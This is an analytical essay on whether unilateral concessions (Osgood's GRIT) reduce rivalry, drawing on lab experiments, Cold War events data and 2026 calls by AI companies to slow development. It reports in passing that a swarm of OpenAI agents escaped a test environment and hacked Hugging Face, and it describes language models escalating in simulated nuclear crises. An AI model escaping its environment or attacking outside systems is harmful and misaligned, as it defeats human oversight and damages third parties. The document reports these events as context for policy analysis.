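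A balanced proposal may have signalled good intentions, or cooperative people may simply have been more likely to propose one. To look for a signal, Andreoni and colleagues studied players who had proposed a balanced division but saw the computer choose a different balanced one, so they could tell that their partner had also proposed one. In the last ten games, these players cooperated more often than players whose own proposal was chosen, who learned less about their partner. There was no such difference over all 20 games, and only 44 people took part in these sessions, so the evidence for a signal is tentative.

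Players can also exchange proposals before anyone takes a risk. In pledge-and-review bargaining, each party proposes its own contribution to a shared project, then all decide whether to accept the whole set of pledges. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version. It made groups more efficient in every setting, although in theory it should have raised contributions only if players were uncertain about the value of future payoffs. The improvement lasted best where there was no uncertainty.

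Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the procedure lets conditional cooperators test their partners without risk. A GRIT initiator has to give something up to learn how the rival will respond, whereas a party making a pledge can see what the others offer before its own contribution takes effect. But the procedure works only if the rival is willing to take part, and Osgood designed unilateral steps for rivals who might not be.

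## How far do the results carry over to states?

Osgood wrote for governments, but most subjects in these experiments were individuals who played strangers for small sums. Governments decide as groups, have far more to lose, answer to people at home, often can't tell exactly what a rival has done, and remember decades of conflict. Any of these differences could change how they treat a concession.

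### What changes when a government is the player

Groups tend to compete more than individuals do. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals, all in situations where the parties had both shared and opposing interests. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups. A believable concession removes the fear but not the greed, so it should work better on a frightened government than on a greedy one.

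Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT drew the most cooperation from groups as well as from individuals, but a 1971 experiment by Wilson suggests otherwise. As Crescenzi, Best and Kwon explain in *Reciprocity in International Studies* (2010), Wilson's subjects were two-man teams of students who thought they were playing similar teams. Tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation, followed by a harsher program that answered each defection with two of its own. Two conciliatory programs did worst. They matched the team's moves but never defected more than two or three times in a row, so they regularly offered a way out of a deadlock.

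The results may differ because the GRIT program's concessions came with explanations, while a rule like Wilson's consists only of moves. Players also lose less by defecting against Wilson's rule. With payoffs of 40, 20, 0 and −20, a team that always defected against the more generous program would collect 40 units every third round, or about 13 a round. Constant cooperation would still earn more, at 20 a round, but its advantage was less obvious than against tit-for-tat.

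The stakes are harder to study, because no experimenter can put a nation's survival at risk. Among Yamagishi and colleagues' less generous subjects, a fivefold rise in the stakes cut cooperation by about two-thirds. Hensel and Diehl (1994), as summarized by Crescenzi and colleagues, studied why some states do not answer a military threat with force. Threatened states were less likely to respond in kind when little was at stake, when the threat involved no violence, or when they were much weaker than their opponent. They were more likely to respond in kind if they had a history of conflict with the opponent or faced civil conflict. Concessions may work differently from threats, but restraint seems to be hardest in the situations that worried Osgood.

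Domestic politics can also make a state's signals unclear. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, suggest that Soviet hard-liners and moderates in the late 1980s could both send signals to Washington, and that these signals conflicted. A programmed opponent has no factions, so if its note promises cooperation, its next move is cooperative.

Even when a government is united, its rival may disagree with it about what each side has done. Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that détente collapsed partly because each superpower thought the other was taking advantage of its restraint. In their view, reciprocity works best when the parties expect a long relationship, the stakes are regular, information about the other side's actions is reliable and feedback is quick. They thought economic relations were more likely than military ones to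 meet these conditions.

More forgiving strategies can help. In a computer tournament that Wu and Axelrod reported in 1995, 1 per cent of moves went wrong, and the best strategy was a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes overlooked a defection. With more errors, a "contrite" version did better. It does not retaliate when punished for its own defection. But a government can be contrite only if it knows that it made the mistake, and two governments that disagree about what happened will each expect the other to be contrite.

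The long histories between states also make the laboratory results harder to apply to them. A subject's past with a programmed opponent consists of a few dozen trials, while India and Pakistan have been rivals since 1947. Rajmaira (1997) found that long memories shaped what those two states expected of each other more than recent exchanges did. Crescenzi and colleagues point out that states expecting to face each other for decades have the most to gain from cooperating, but have often been enemies for decades already. However, Lebovic (2003) found that both superpowers were readier to tolerate hostile acts after a period of cooperation, which supports Osgood's view that concessions build up some credit.

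### What each side expects to work

A government will not try a concession if it thinks only pressure works on its rival. Rothbart and Hallmark had subjects read about two imaginary nations, both developing weapons likely to raise the risk of war. Half the subjects played one country's defence minister and half played the other's. They then judged how well policies ranging from coercive to conciliatory would change the behaviour of their own country or the other one. Subjects thought coercion would work relatively better on the other country than on their own. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which subjects merely imagined being citizens of one country or the other.

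Both groups of ministers read about the same conflict, so they could not both be right. Each would have chosen threats that it expected its own side to resist. This bias could also undermine a successful concession. If the rival responds cooperatively, officials who believe in pressure can conclude that their earlier threats worked and that they should make more.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics to look for similar thinking. They found evidence in both countries of security-dilemma reasoning, in which each side sees its own measures as defensive and does not realize that they look threatening to the other. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective was a less reliable remedy than scholars had supposed, and it could backfire. A leader who wants to return a concession has to defend that choice to the public,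 even though the public does not make nuclear policy.

### Simulated governments

Some researchers have tried to bring the missing features into the laboratory. Crow (1963), in *A Study of Strategic Doctrines Using the Inter-Nation Simulation*, tested Osgood's strategy in an exercise where small teams run imaginary countries. The teams divide resources between consumption and arms, negotiate, form alliances and go to war, and leaders who neglect their public can lose office. The exercise therefore includes domestic politics and third countries, which a prisoner's dilemma leaves out. But the designer decides how much discontent a policy causes, so the results partly reflect the designer's theory of politics. Each session also needs dozens of players and produces only one history, so it is hard to repeat a test often enough to rule out chance.

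*Defense Games and Arms Races* (Holmes, 2009) describes a game run by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, in which specialists played the nuclear powers. In most cases, a majority of the states, including Russia, responded to unilateral American restraint by building up their nuclear forces as far as they could afford. When the United States took its forces off alert, three of the seven other states put theirs on alert. When it made its command system more open, four made their own plans more secret.

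The game is evidence of what those experts believed about Russia and the other powers, and they may have been right. But Holmes, a former vice-president of the foundation, was arguing for American military superiority. He describes no comparison game in which the United States kept arming, so it is hard to know whether the simulated states built up in response to American restraint or would have done so anyway.

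Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play the governments. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest step they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices.

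In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually took actions as mild as those it had announced. Its opponents learned to escalate because its restraint made this safe, and it lost all four games. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight.

This resembles what happened to unconditional cooperators in the laboratory, but Payne's game is a poor test of GRIT. Every contest ended with a winner, so the two sides had little to gain by cooperating. GPT-5.2 showed restraint by escalating less, but it made no offer and didn't invite its opponent to respond. Because no model made a concession, the games can't show whether an opponent would have returned one.

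Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing concessions. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, including 25 on arms control in which the model had to advise a state either to cooperate with an agreement or to refuse. GLM, the most reluctant model, advised refusal 72 per cent of the time, while ERNIE advised cooperation 59 per cent of the time. Each model answered every arms-control question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 65 per cent of the questions.

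The models might have answered differently if they had not been limited to two options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control cases, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation instead, which is closer to matching than to GRIT.

Before recruiting people, a researcher can use language models to test cheaply whether a scenario is clear and how much its wording matters. Officials may also consult such models, so their advice is worth studying for its own sake. But the models cannot replace data on governments. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the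 experts.

A model also loses nothing if its imaginary country is destroyed, and it has no voters or generals to satisfy unless the researcher writes them into the scenario. Its training texts include a great deal of strategic theory, so it may repeat the ideas the researcher wants to test. It may also draw on a country's reputation. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

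### Counting what real states do

Political scientists who study reciprocity between states usually work with events data, which are records of summits, protests, troop movements and other events reported by reputable public sources. In the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, the collection that Schneider and colleagues extended, coders place each event on a 15-point scale of cooperation and conflict. A state's net cooperation in a given month is the weighted sum of its friendly acts minus the weighted sum of its hostile ones. If one state's net cooperation tends to rise after the other's does, that is some evidence of reciprocity.

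Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, found that each power's behaviour was a fairly stable mixture of reciprocating the others' actions and continuing its own past behaviour out of bureaucratic routine. None of the three became more cooperative after hostile treatment, according to Crescenzi and colleagues, which counts against bullying as a strategy. When both China and the Soviet Union were getting on better with the United States, they became more hostile to each other. A concession to one rival can therefore alienate another, which can't happen in a two-player game.

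In a later study of the United States and China, Goldstein (1995) found that states return less than they receive and change course slowly. An observer could easily miss such a response, as an example based on the arms-race model that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in 1939 shows. Suppose a state's arms level each year is 80 per cent of its own level plus 10 per cent of its rival's level, both from the year before, plus a fixed amount that it wants for its own reasons. If the rival cuts its arms by 10 units and keeps them there, the state reduces its own by 1 unit in the first year and by 2.4 units after three years, and the reduction approaches 5 units over time. If a new leader wants 1 more unit in the first year for unrelated reasons, the two changes cancel and an observer sees no response that year.

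Goldstein and Freeman also used their estimates to simulate a state that kept making concessions. Schneider and colleagues report that a version of GRIT with steadily growing cooperation performed best, and that a simpler version improved relations for as long as the initiator kept it up. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman argue that game theory, psychology and statistical work all support combining cooperative initiatives with reciprocal responses. However, the simulations assume that a rival would respond to a long campaign of concessions as it had responded to occasional friendly gestures. A government that noticed the change in policy might become more trusting, or more inclined to wait for the next concession.

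Reciprocity varied a good deal during the Cold War. Schneider and colleagues estimated how much the Soviet score changed in the same month for every point of change in the American score:

| President | Months of data | Soviet change per American point | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman (from 1948) | 60 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Eisenhower | 96 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Kennedy | 35 | 0.39 | Not quite |
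| Johnson | 61 | 0.03 | No |
| Nixon | 68 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ford | 28 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Carter | 48 | 0.11 | No |
| Reagan | 96 | 0.46 | Yes |

Figures like these can't establish cause. When two governments' scores move together within a month, either government may have led, or both may have reacted to a war somewhere else. A summit or a treaty counts as cooperation by both sides, which makes the governments look reciprocal even if neither was responding to the other. A government may also act on what it expects its rival to do next, so that the response comes before the concession. The figures come from public sources, so quiet concessions are missing.

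Whether researchers find reciprocity also depends on their methods. Crescenzi and colleagues reproduce a table of pre-1990 studies in which about as many studies of the great powers found no reciprocity as found it to be a general rule. Rajmaira and Ward (1990) found no short-term reciprocity among the three powers once they allowed for long-run patterns. They concluded that relations drifted around a normal level and returned to it after a crisis. If they are right, the effect of a single concession will soon wear off, and the initiator has to shift the normal level, which takes years. Middle Eastern rivals look more responsive. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) used computer-coded events and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with sustained conflicts. But the pairs also reciprocated hostility,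 and Crescenzi and colleagues report that reciprocity was not enough to produce lasting cooperation.

Schneider and colleagues also tested whether Gorbachev's unilateral initiatives had an effect beyond that of his coming to power, and found none. They measured changes in Soviet behaviour, so their test could not show whether the United States reciprocated.

### Strategies in a crisis

Other researchers classify the whole strategy that a government follows during a dispute, which is closer to what an experimenter does. Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, used events data from 20 serious twentieth-century disputes to sort strategies into bullying, reciprocating, appeasing, and trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war.

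The ranking agrees with much of the laboratory evidence, but success means something different here. By Leng and Wheeler's standard, a state succeeds if it stands its ground until both sides back down, even if the two remain bitter enemies, whereas Osgood wanted to reduce the hostility. Governments also choose their strategies, while an experimenter assigns them at random. A government may reciprocate because its opponent already seems reasonable, and bully because it expects a fight. The disputes would then end differently even if the strategies made no difference. The twenty disputes have only 40 sides, too few to compare four strategies while also allowing for differences in power, alliances and stakes.

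*Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng, 1993) also found that reciprocating succeeded more often when a state showed its resolve before offering any cooperative initiative, combined firmness with flexibility and stated its intentions openly. Lindskold's experiments likewise support stating intentions openly, and give weaker support to responding equally to earlier attacks. Showing resolve first is harder to reconcile with GRIT, which starts with a concession. But Leng studied crises in which the states were already making military threats, and Osgood's initiator had already shown its resolve by building a nuclear arsenal. A government could follow both Leng's advice and GRIT by standing firm during a crisis and making its first concession once the crisis has passed.

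Patchen's advice to reciprocate in general and concede in a deadlock drew on both experiments and studies of states. Their findings agreed, which is reassuring because the two kinds of research have different weaknesses. However, the evidence from states is much stronger for reciprocity than for unilateral initiatives, because governments react to each other every month but seldom attempt a sustained series of unilateral concessions.

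### The Kennedy experiment

The best-known attempt began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy called for a "strategy of peace" in a speech and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. That month the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hot line between their capitals, and by the end of the summer they had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this the Kennedy experiment and argued in 1967 that it had worked, because the Soviet Union reciprocated the American steps in proportion, at least for a time.

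The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* reports that both sides also slowed the production of material for nuclear weapons, trimmed their defence budgets and withdrew some troops from the front in Central Europe. It adds that Etzioni overlooked initiatives that continued under President Johnson. Etzioni thought that the process had stalled because West Germany objected to further steps, an election year was about to begin, and the administration worried that hopes in the West were rising too fast.

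The improvement has several other possible explanations. In Schneider and colleagues' data, Soviet behaviour towards the United States reached one of its two lowest points during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Relations were likely to improve after that whatever Kennedy said, and the crisis had made the danger of war clear to both leaders. Khrushchev may also have become accommodating because Kennedy had stood firm over Cuba, which would fit Leng's finding about showing resolve first. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to seek better relations, including the cost of the arms race and its worsening quarrel with China.

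The steps also required fairly small sacrifices. The treaty allowed underground testing, so both sides could go on developing new weapons. Kennedy's promise not to test was conditional, so it resembled an announced policy of matching more than an Osgood initiative that continues even when the other side doesn't reciprocate.

If American initiatives drove Soviet behaviour, Soviet steps should have followed American ones closely. The monthly figures offer modest support for this at best. The link was fairly strong under Kennedy but fell just short of statistical significance over 35 months, and it disappeared under Johnson. However, monthly scores would miss some of what the Belfer Center describes, since governments set defence budgets once a year and may cut the production of nuclear material without much publicity. The events of 1963 still suggest that rivals can return such steps, even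 within a year of nearly going to war.

### Rivals that arm for their own reasons

Sceptics say that advocates of restraint misunderstand why states arm. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that supports nuclear modernization, criticized the "action-reaction" theory that each side builds weapons because the other does. The institute argued that the theory goes largely unchallenged because few people know how the superpowers behaved during the Cold War.

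*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), Dodge's study for the same institute, develops the case with examples going back to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Dodge argues that adversaries arm to achieve political goals and pay little attention to what the United States does. After the Cold War, the United States reduced its forces, stopped nuclear testing and almost stopped modernizing its arsenal. In Dodge's account, no adversary reciprocated, and China began a major build-up. Dodge also points to missile defence, which the United States agreed by treaty to limit tightly in 1972. The Soviet Union then expanded its arsenal of warheads. When the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, Russia signed an agreement to reduce its offensive forces.

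Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The United States was also putting more warheads on its missiles in the 1970s, so the Soviet Union was not simply exploiting American restraint. In 1991 Gorbachev answered President George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons with similar measures in little more than a week, which contradicts the claim that nobody reciprocated. In Dodge's cases, as in Etzioni's, nobody knows what the rival would have done if the United States had acted differently. A state that keeps building after a concession might have built even faster without one.

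But the sceptics' main point is right for most of the experiments in earlier sections, whose payoffs excluded rivals that prefer an arms race to mutual disarmament. Some governments may have this preference because they want weapons to change a border, intimidate a neighbour or satisfy powerful interests at home. Game theorists call these deadlock preferences. Suppose a rival values arming alone at 40, both sides arming at 20, both disarming at 0 and disarming alone at −20. It will arm whatever the other side does, and the prospect of future cooperation gives it no reason to disarm, because it already prefers the arms race.

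Crescenzi and colleagues report that Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) found that reciprocity does not work on a rival with these preferences, however often the two sides interact. Downs, Rocke and Siverson thought that linking disarmament to another issue might work. In the example, a trade agreement worth 30 to the rival, on condition that it disarms, would make mutual disarmament worth more to it than the arms race, but such an offer is a bargain rather than a unilateral concession.

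An initiator seldom knows which kind of rival it faces. Horowitz noted that a policy of unilateral steps makes sense only if the other side takes it seriously and does not exploit it. The initiator could make a few small concessions to find out, but slow and partial reciprocity makes this test much less informative between states than in a laboratory. Suppose the initiator starts out thinking that there is an even chance that its rival has deadlock preferences and will never respond. The alternative is a willing rival that answers each step with a fixed probability. After a run of unanswered steps, the chance that the rival has deadlock preferences is:

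| Unanswered steps | If a willing rival answers half of all steps | If a willing rival answers one step in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% |
| 3 | 89% | 66% |
| 5 | 97% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% |

With the less responsive rival, the initiator needs about ten unanswered steps to become as sure as it would be after three with the more responsive one. Each step leaves the initiator somewhat worse off if the rival is arming for its own purposes. The Belfer Center defends Kennedy's approach on the grounds that the United States could have reversed its steps without much harm to its security. Reversible steps limit this loss, but a rival has less reason to trust a step that the initiator can easily take back.

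## What do the experiments imply for signals of restraint in AI?

A company or government developing AI can signal restraint by visibly limiting its own capability or pace to show a rival that it does not seek an advantage. The experiments suggest that the rival is most likely to reciprocate if it prefers mutual restraint to a race, can see the step for itself, and has heard a general statement of the initiator's intentions. The initiator must be able to bear the loss if the rival does not reciprocate, and to respond if the rival takes advantage. A prompt reply also helps, because cooperation that starts early tends to last.

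None of the experiments described so far involved choices about AI. In the 20-chip game, students behaved much the same whether or not their chips represented missiles, so calling a game an AI race would probably change little by itself. What the players stand to gain and what they can observe should matter more. Events in the second half of 2026 allow a rough check of these conditions, because the heads of American AI companies called for slower development, some of the companies slowed down, and Chinese officials and researchers replied.

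### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing everyone's progress, but it didn't commit any company to act.

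On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told employees the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with him, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin thought the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

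The essay paired this call for restraint with a request for more pressure on China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

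Beijing replied within two days and, as the headline of Stan's article suggests, treated the plan as Cold War thinking. The commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that the United States wanted to dominate AI, and the foreign ministry spoke of fear-mongering. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead.

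Amodei's September proposals do not test GRIT, because they gave China no concession that it could reciprocate or exploit. He asked other companies to slow down and asked his government to restrict a rival. The only unilateral step among his three main proposals was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

The refusal is also weak evidence of how China would treat a real concession. Suppose an observer thinks the Chinese government is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to restrain itself if the United States does. An unwilling government would certainly have rejected the essay, but a willing one might have had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it because of the chip controls. The rejection then raises the observer's estimate of the chance that China is unwilling from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

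### What the companies gave up

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had slowed down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several unilateral steps. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

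On the same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already stopped training an advanced model in August because of concerns about security and alignment.

These were real sacrifices, and they count against a prediction by the Chinese telecoms expert Ma Jihua. In September, Ma said in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, that "no company will actually slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Ma thought each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

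But a costly signal has to be one that a hostile player would lose too much by sending, and these steps do not clearly meet that standard. A company that is afraid of its own model has a selfish reason to stop training it, whatever it intends towards its rivals. Anthropic said it delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Better protection makes it harder for a Chinese company to steal the weights, so a suspicious observer in Beijing could see the delay as a way of guarding the American lead.

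The size of the sacrifice is also in dispute. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead over China. But Anthropic did not stop its research during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much time each step would buy:

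| Step | Median estimate of its effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model, which Amodei wants the law to require | AI fully automates AI research about 2 months later |

These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. If that forecast is roughly right, the delay used up about 1 per cent of the lead over China, which a company determined to win could easily have accepted. The 14-day wait sounds smaller but would set Anthropic back more, because Anthropic would have to repeat it with every important model. That makes it the better signal, provided outsiders can tell whether Anthropic keeps to it.

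A shared danger may explain OpenAI's halt in August, Altman's offer in September and Anthropic's delay in November more simply than reciprocation does. During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which alarmed the whole industry. Both companies may have been reacting to that, just as two governments can both become friendlier after a crisis. Anthropic said it delayed its training to hold itself to a higher standard, and did not present the delay as an answer to OpenAI.

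Amodei believes that unilateral steps spread, but more through the labour market than through trust. When researchers choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence. If it is accurate, restraint can benefit a company in a way the laboratory games left out, because rivals that refuse to copy the practice lose recruits. The effect would be much weaker between countries, because few researchers choose between an American and a Chinese company for that reason.

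Some restraints would be easier to verify than a delay. Qi notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released strong models in the summer of 2026 that anyone can download. If either company left material about cyberattacks out of a model's training, for example, outsiders could test how well the model hacks, although anyone with enough skill could train the missing knowledge back in.

Rivals could still easily miss the signal in such a step if the company presented it only as protection against misuse and invited no response. Lindskold's subjects seem to have overlooked silent cooperation in the same way. A company that wanted its rivals to follow would have to say so, and a rival that wanted more such steps could publicly match the first one.

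### Seeing the step and surviving it

A government can count missile silos from a satellite, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's delay because Amodei told them. They would struggle to check when training resumes, or whether the company is quietly testing its next model in the meantime. External evaluators working inside the company could confirm such claims, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. That helps reassure American regulators and competitors, but China would have to trust the evaluators too.

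Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at a forum in Hong Kong in December that AI companies might not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they set for it. A company could therefore break a promise by accident, and a rival could not easily tell the accident from cheating. Laboratory subjects who knew that moves could go wrong overlooked some defections, but also became less willing to raise the stakes.

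The two sides disagree on the size of America's lead. Amodei measures it in months. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent. If Chinese officials think they have almost caught up, they may see an American slowdown as an attempt to stop the race before they do.

A short lead can matter more in AI than a few extra missiles did between two powers that could already destroy each other. With the payoffs of 40, 20, 0 and −20 and a continuation probability of 0.9, constant cooperation against a matcher earns 200 units on average and constant defection earns 40. If the first defection also carried a 16 per cent chance of winning a permanent lead worth 1,000 units, defection would be as attractive as cooperation. The matcher's threat to stop cooperating would no longer deter defection, because a player who wins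 the permanent lead does not need anyone's cooperation.

Fear of an accident, by contrast, favours restraint. If racing also carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, the chance of a permanent lead has to reach 26 per cent before defection looks as good as restraint. Whether restraint is rational therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each side believes AI is.

An unanswered concession is harder for the initiator to tolerate when the other side might gain a permanent lead. In Osgood's proposal, the initiator kept enough weapons to destroy an attacker, so small losses did not threaten its security. The nearest American equivalent is probably the supply of advanced chips. As long as the United States and its allies have far more computing power than China, they can slow down for a while and speed up again if China does not respond. This is a reason to keep existing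 export controls during a slowdown, and Amodei wrote in November of "holding the line" on them.

But in September he had asked for tighter controls. GRIT includes keeping the capacity to respond, but not adding pressure while asking for cooperation, because Osgood warned against mixing threats with promises. Lindskold's subjects were slower to believe promises from an opponent who had just used more force than they had.

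It is also unclear who the players are. Stan observes that China's commerce ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Donald Trump had rejected the idea, and on the day Beijing replied, he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Anthropic can delay its own training but cannot relax export controls, which may be the concession China values most. The American government can relax them, but it wanted to stay ahead.

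In a two-player game, the initiator gives something to the side whose behaviour it wants to change, but when an American AI company slows down alone, its domestic competitors are the first to benefit. Anthropic's delay gave OpenAI, Google and xAI six weeks to catch up or pull ahead, whatever China did. An initiator in this position needs its domestic rivals to reciprocate before it can do much about China.

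Restraint by a company can also look commercially motivated. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was urging everyone to slow down while it was winning the race and preparing to go public. Across the Pacific, Ma likewise concluded that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) added that the companies were still accelerating in computing power, new models and preparations to go public.

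Reactive devaluation would make Chinese readers suspicious of almost any American proposal, but here they hardly had to guess at the motive. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* states that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A step that plainly costs the initiator money is harder to dismiss. Shares in AI companies fell after the September calls, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. Both facts suggest that the slowdown was not only a commercial manoeuvre, though neither shows goodwill towards China.

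Amodei did state a general intention, and in the laboratory such statements made conciliation more effective. But the laboratory subjects received a note saying that the other player wanted to reduce conflict with them. Amodei wrote mainly for American companies and legislators. His stated aim was to reduce the danger from AI while keeping the lead over China, so a Chinese official who believed him would still have had little reason to expect better treatment.

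### What China appears to want

A concession works best on a rival that already prefers mutual restraint and whose only doubt is whether the other side does too. The Chinese replies suggest China prefers restraint on some things but not others.

Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report, says that China doubts predictions of an AI catastrophe. It reports that Chinese officials see AI as an ordinary technology that careful planning can turn to the nation's advantage, and see the American warnings as a pretext for containing China. Many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology. Officials who think this way would put the chance of disaster in the calculation above near zero, so a slowdown would seem to them to have only disadvantages.

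Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays a South China Morning Post report of 3 December on a forum held in Hong Kong the day before. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

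Neither Gao nor Gong rejected all restraint. Gao thought restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. China also requires companies to register their models and obtain approval before public release. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reported that other Chinese experts said even the winner of a race would not escape AI's risks.

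These are advisers and commentators, whose public remarks may differ from what the government would accept in private. If their remarks are a fair guide, China may be close to a deadlock preference on the overall pace of AI and closer to a perceptual dilemma on specific dangers. An American initiator would then do better to choose a step that addresses a specific danger. Amodei's waiting period comes fairly close to doing that. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement, and this overlaps with Gao's concern about systems that change their own goals. An American company could explain the waiting period in Gao's terms and invite Chinese companies to adopt their own version.

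After their summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced an even narrower agreement to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Like the hot line of 1963, this required very little of either side. It shows that the governments can cooperate while rejecting a slowdown, but they agreed to it jointly, so neither was returning the other's concession.

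The follow-up has been slow. By December the status of both arrangements was unclear, and the officials expected to discuss them did not appear to have met at the November summit in Shenzhen. States normally reply to each other slowly, but if a lead lasts only 6 to 12 months, a government that takes a year to answer a concession may do so after the lead is gone.

### Concede, negotiate or apply pressure

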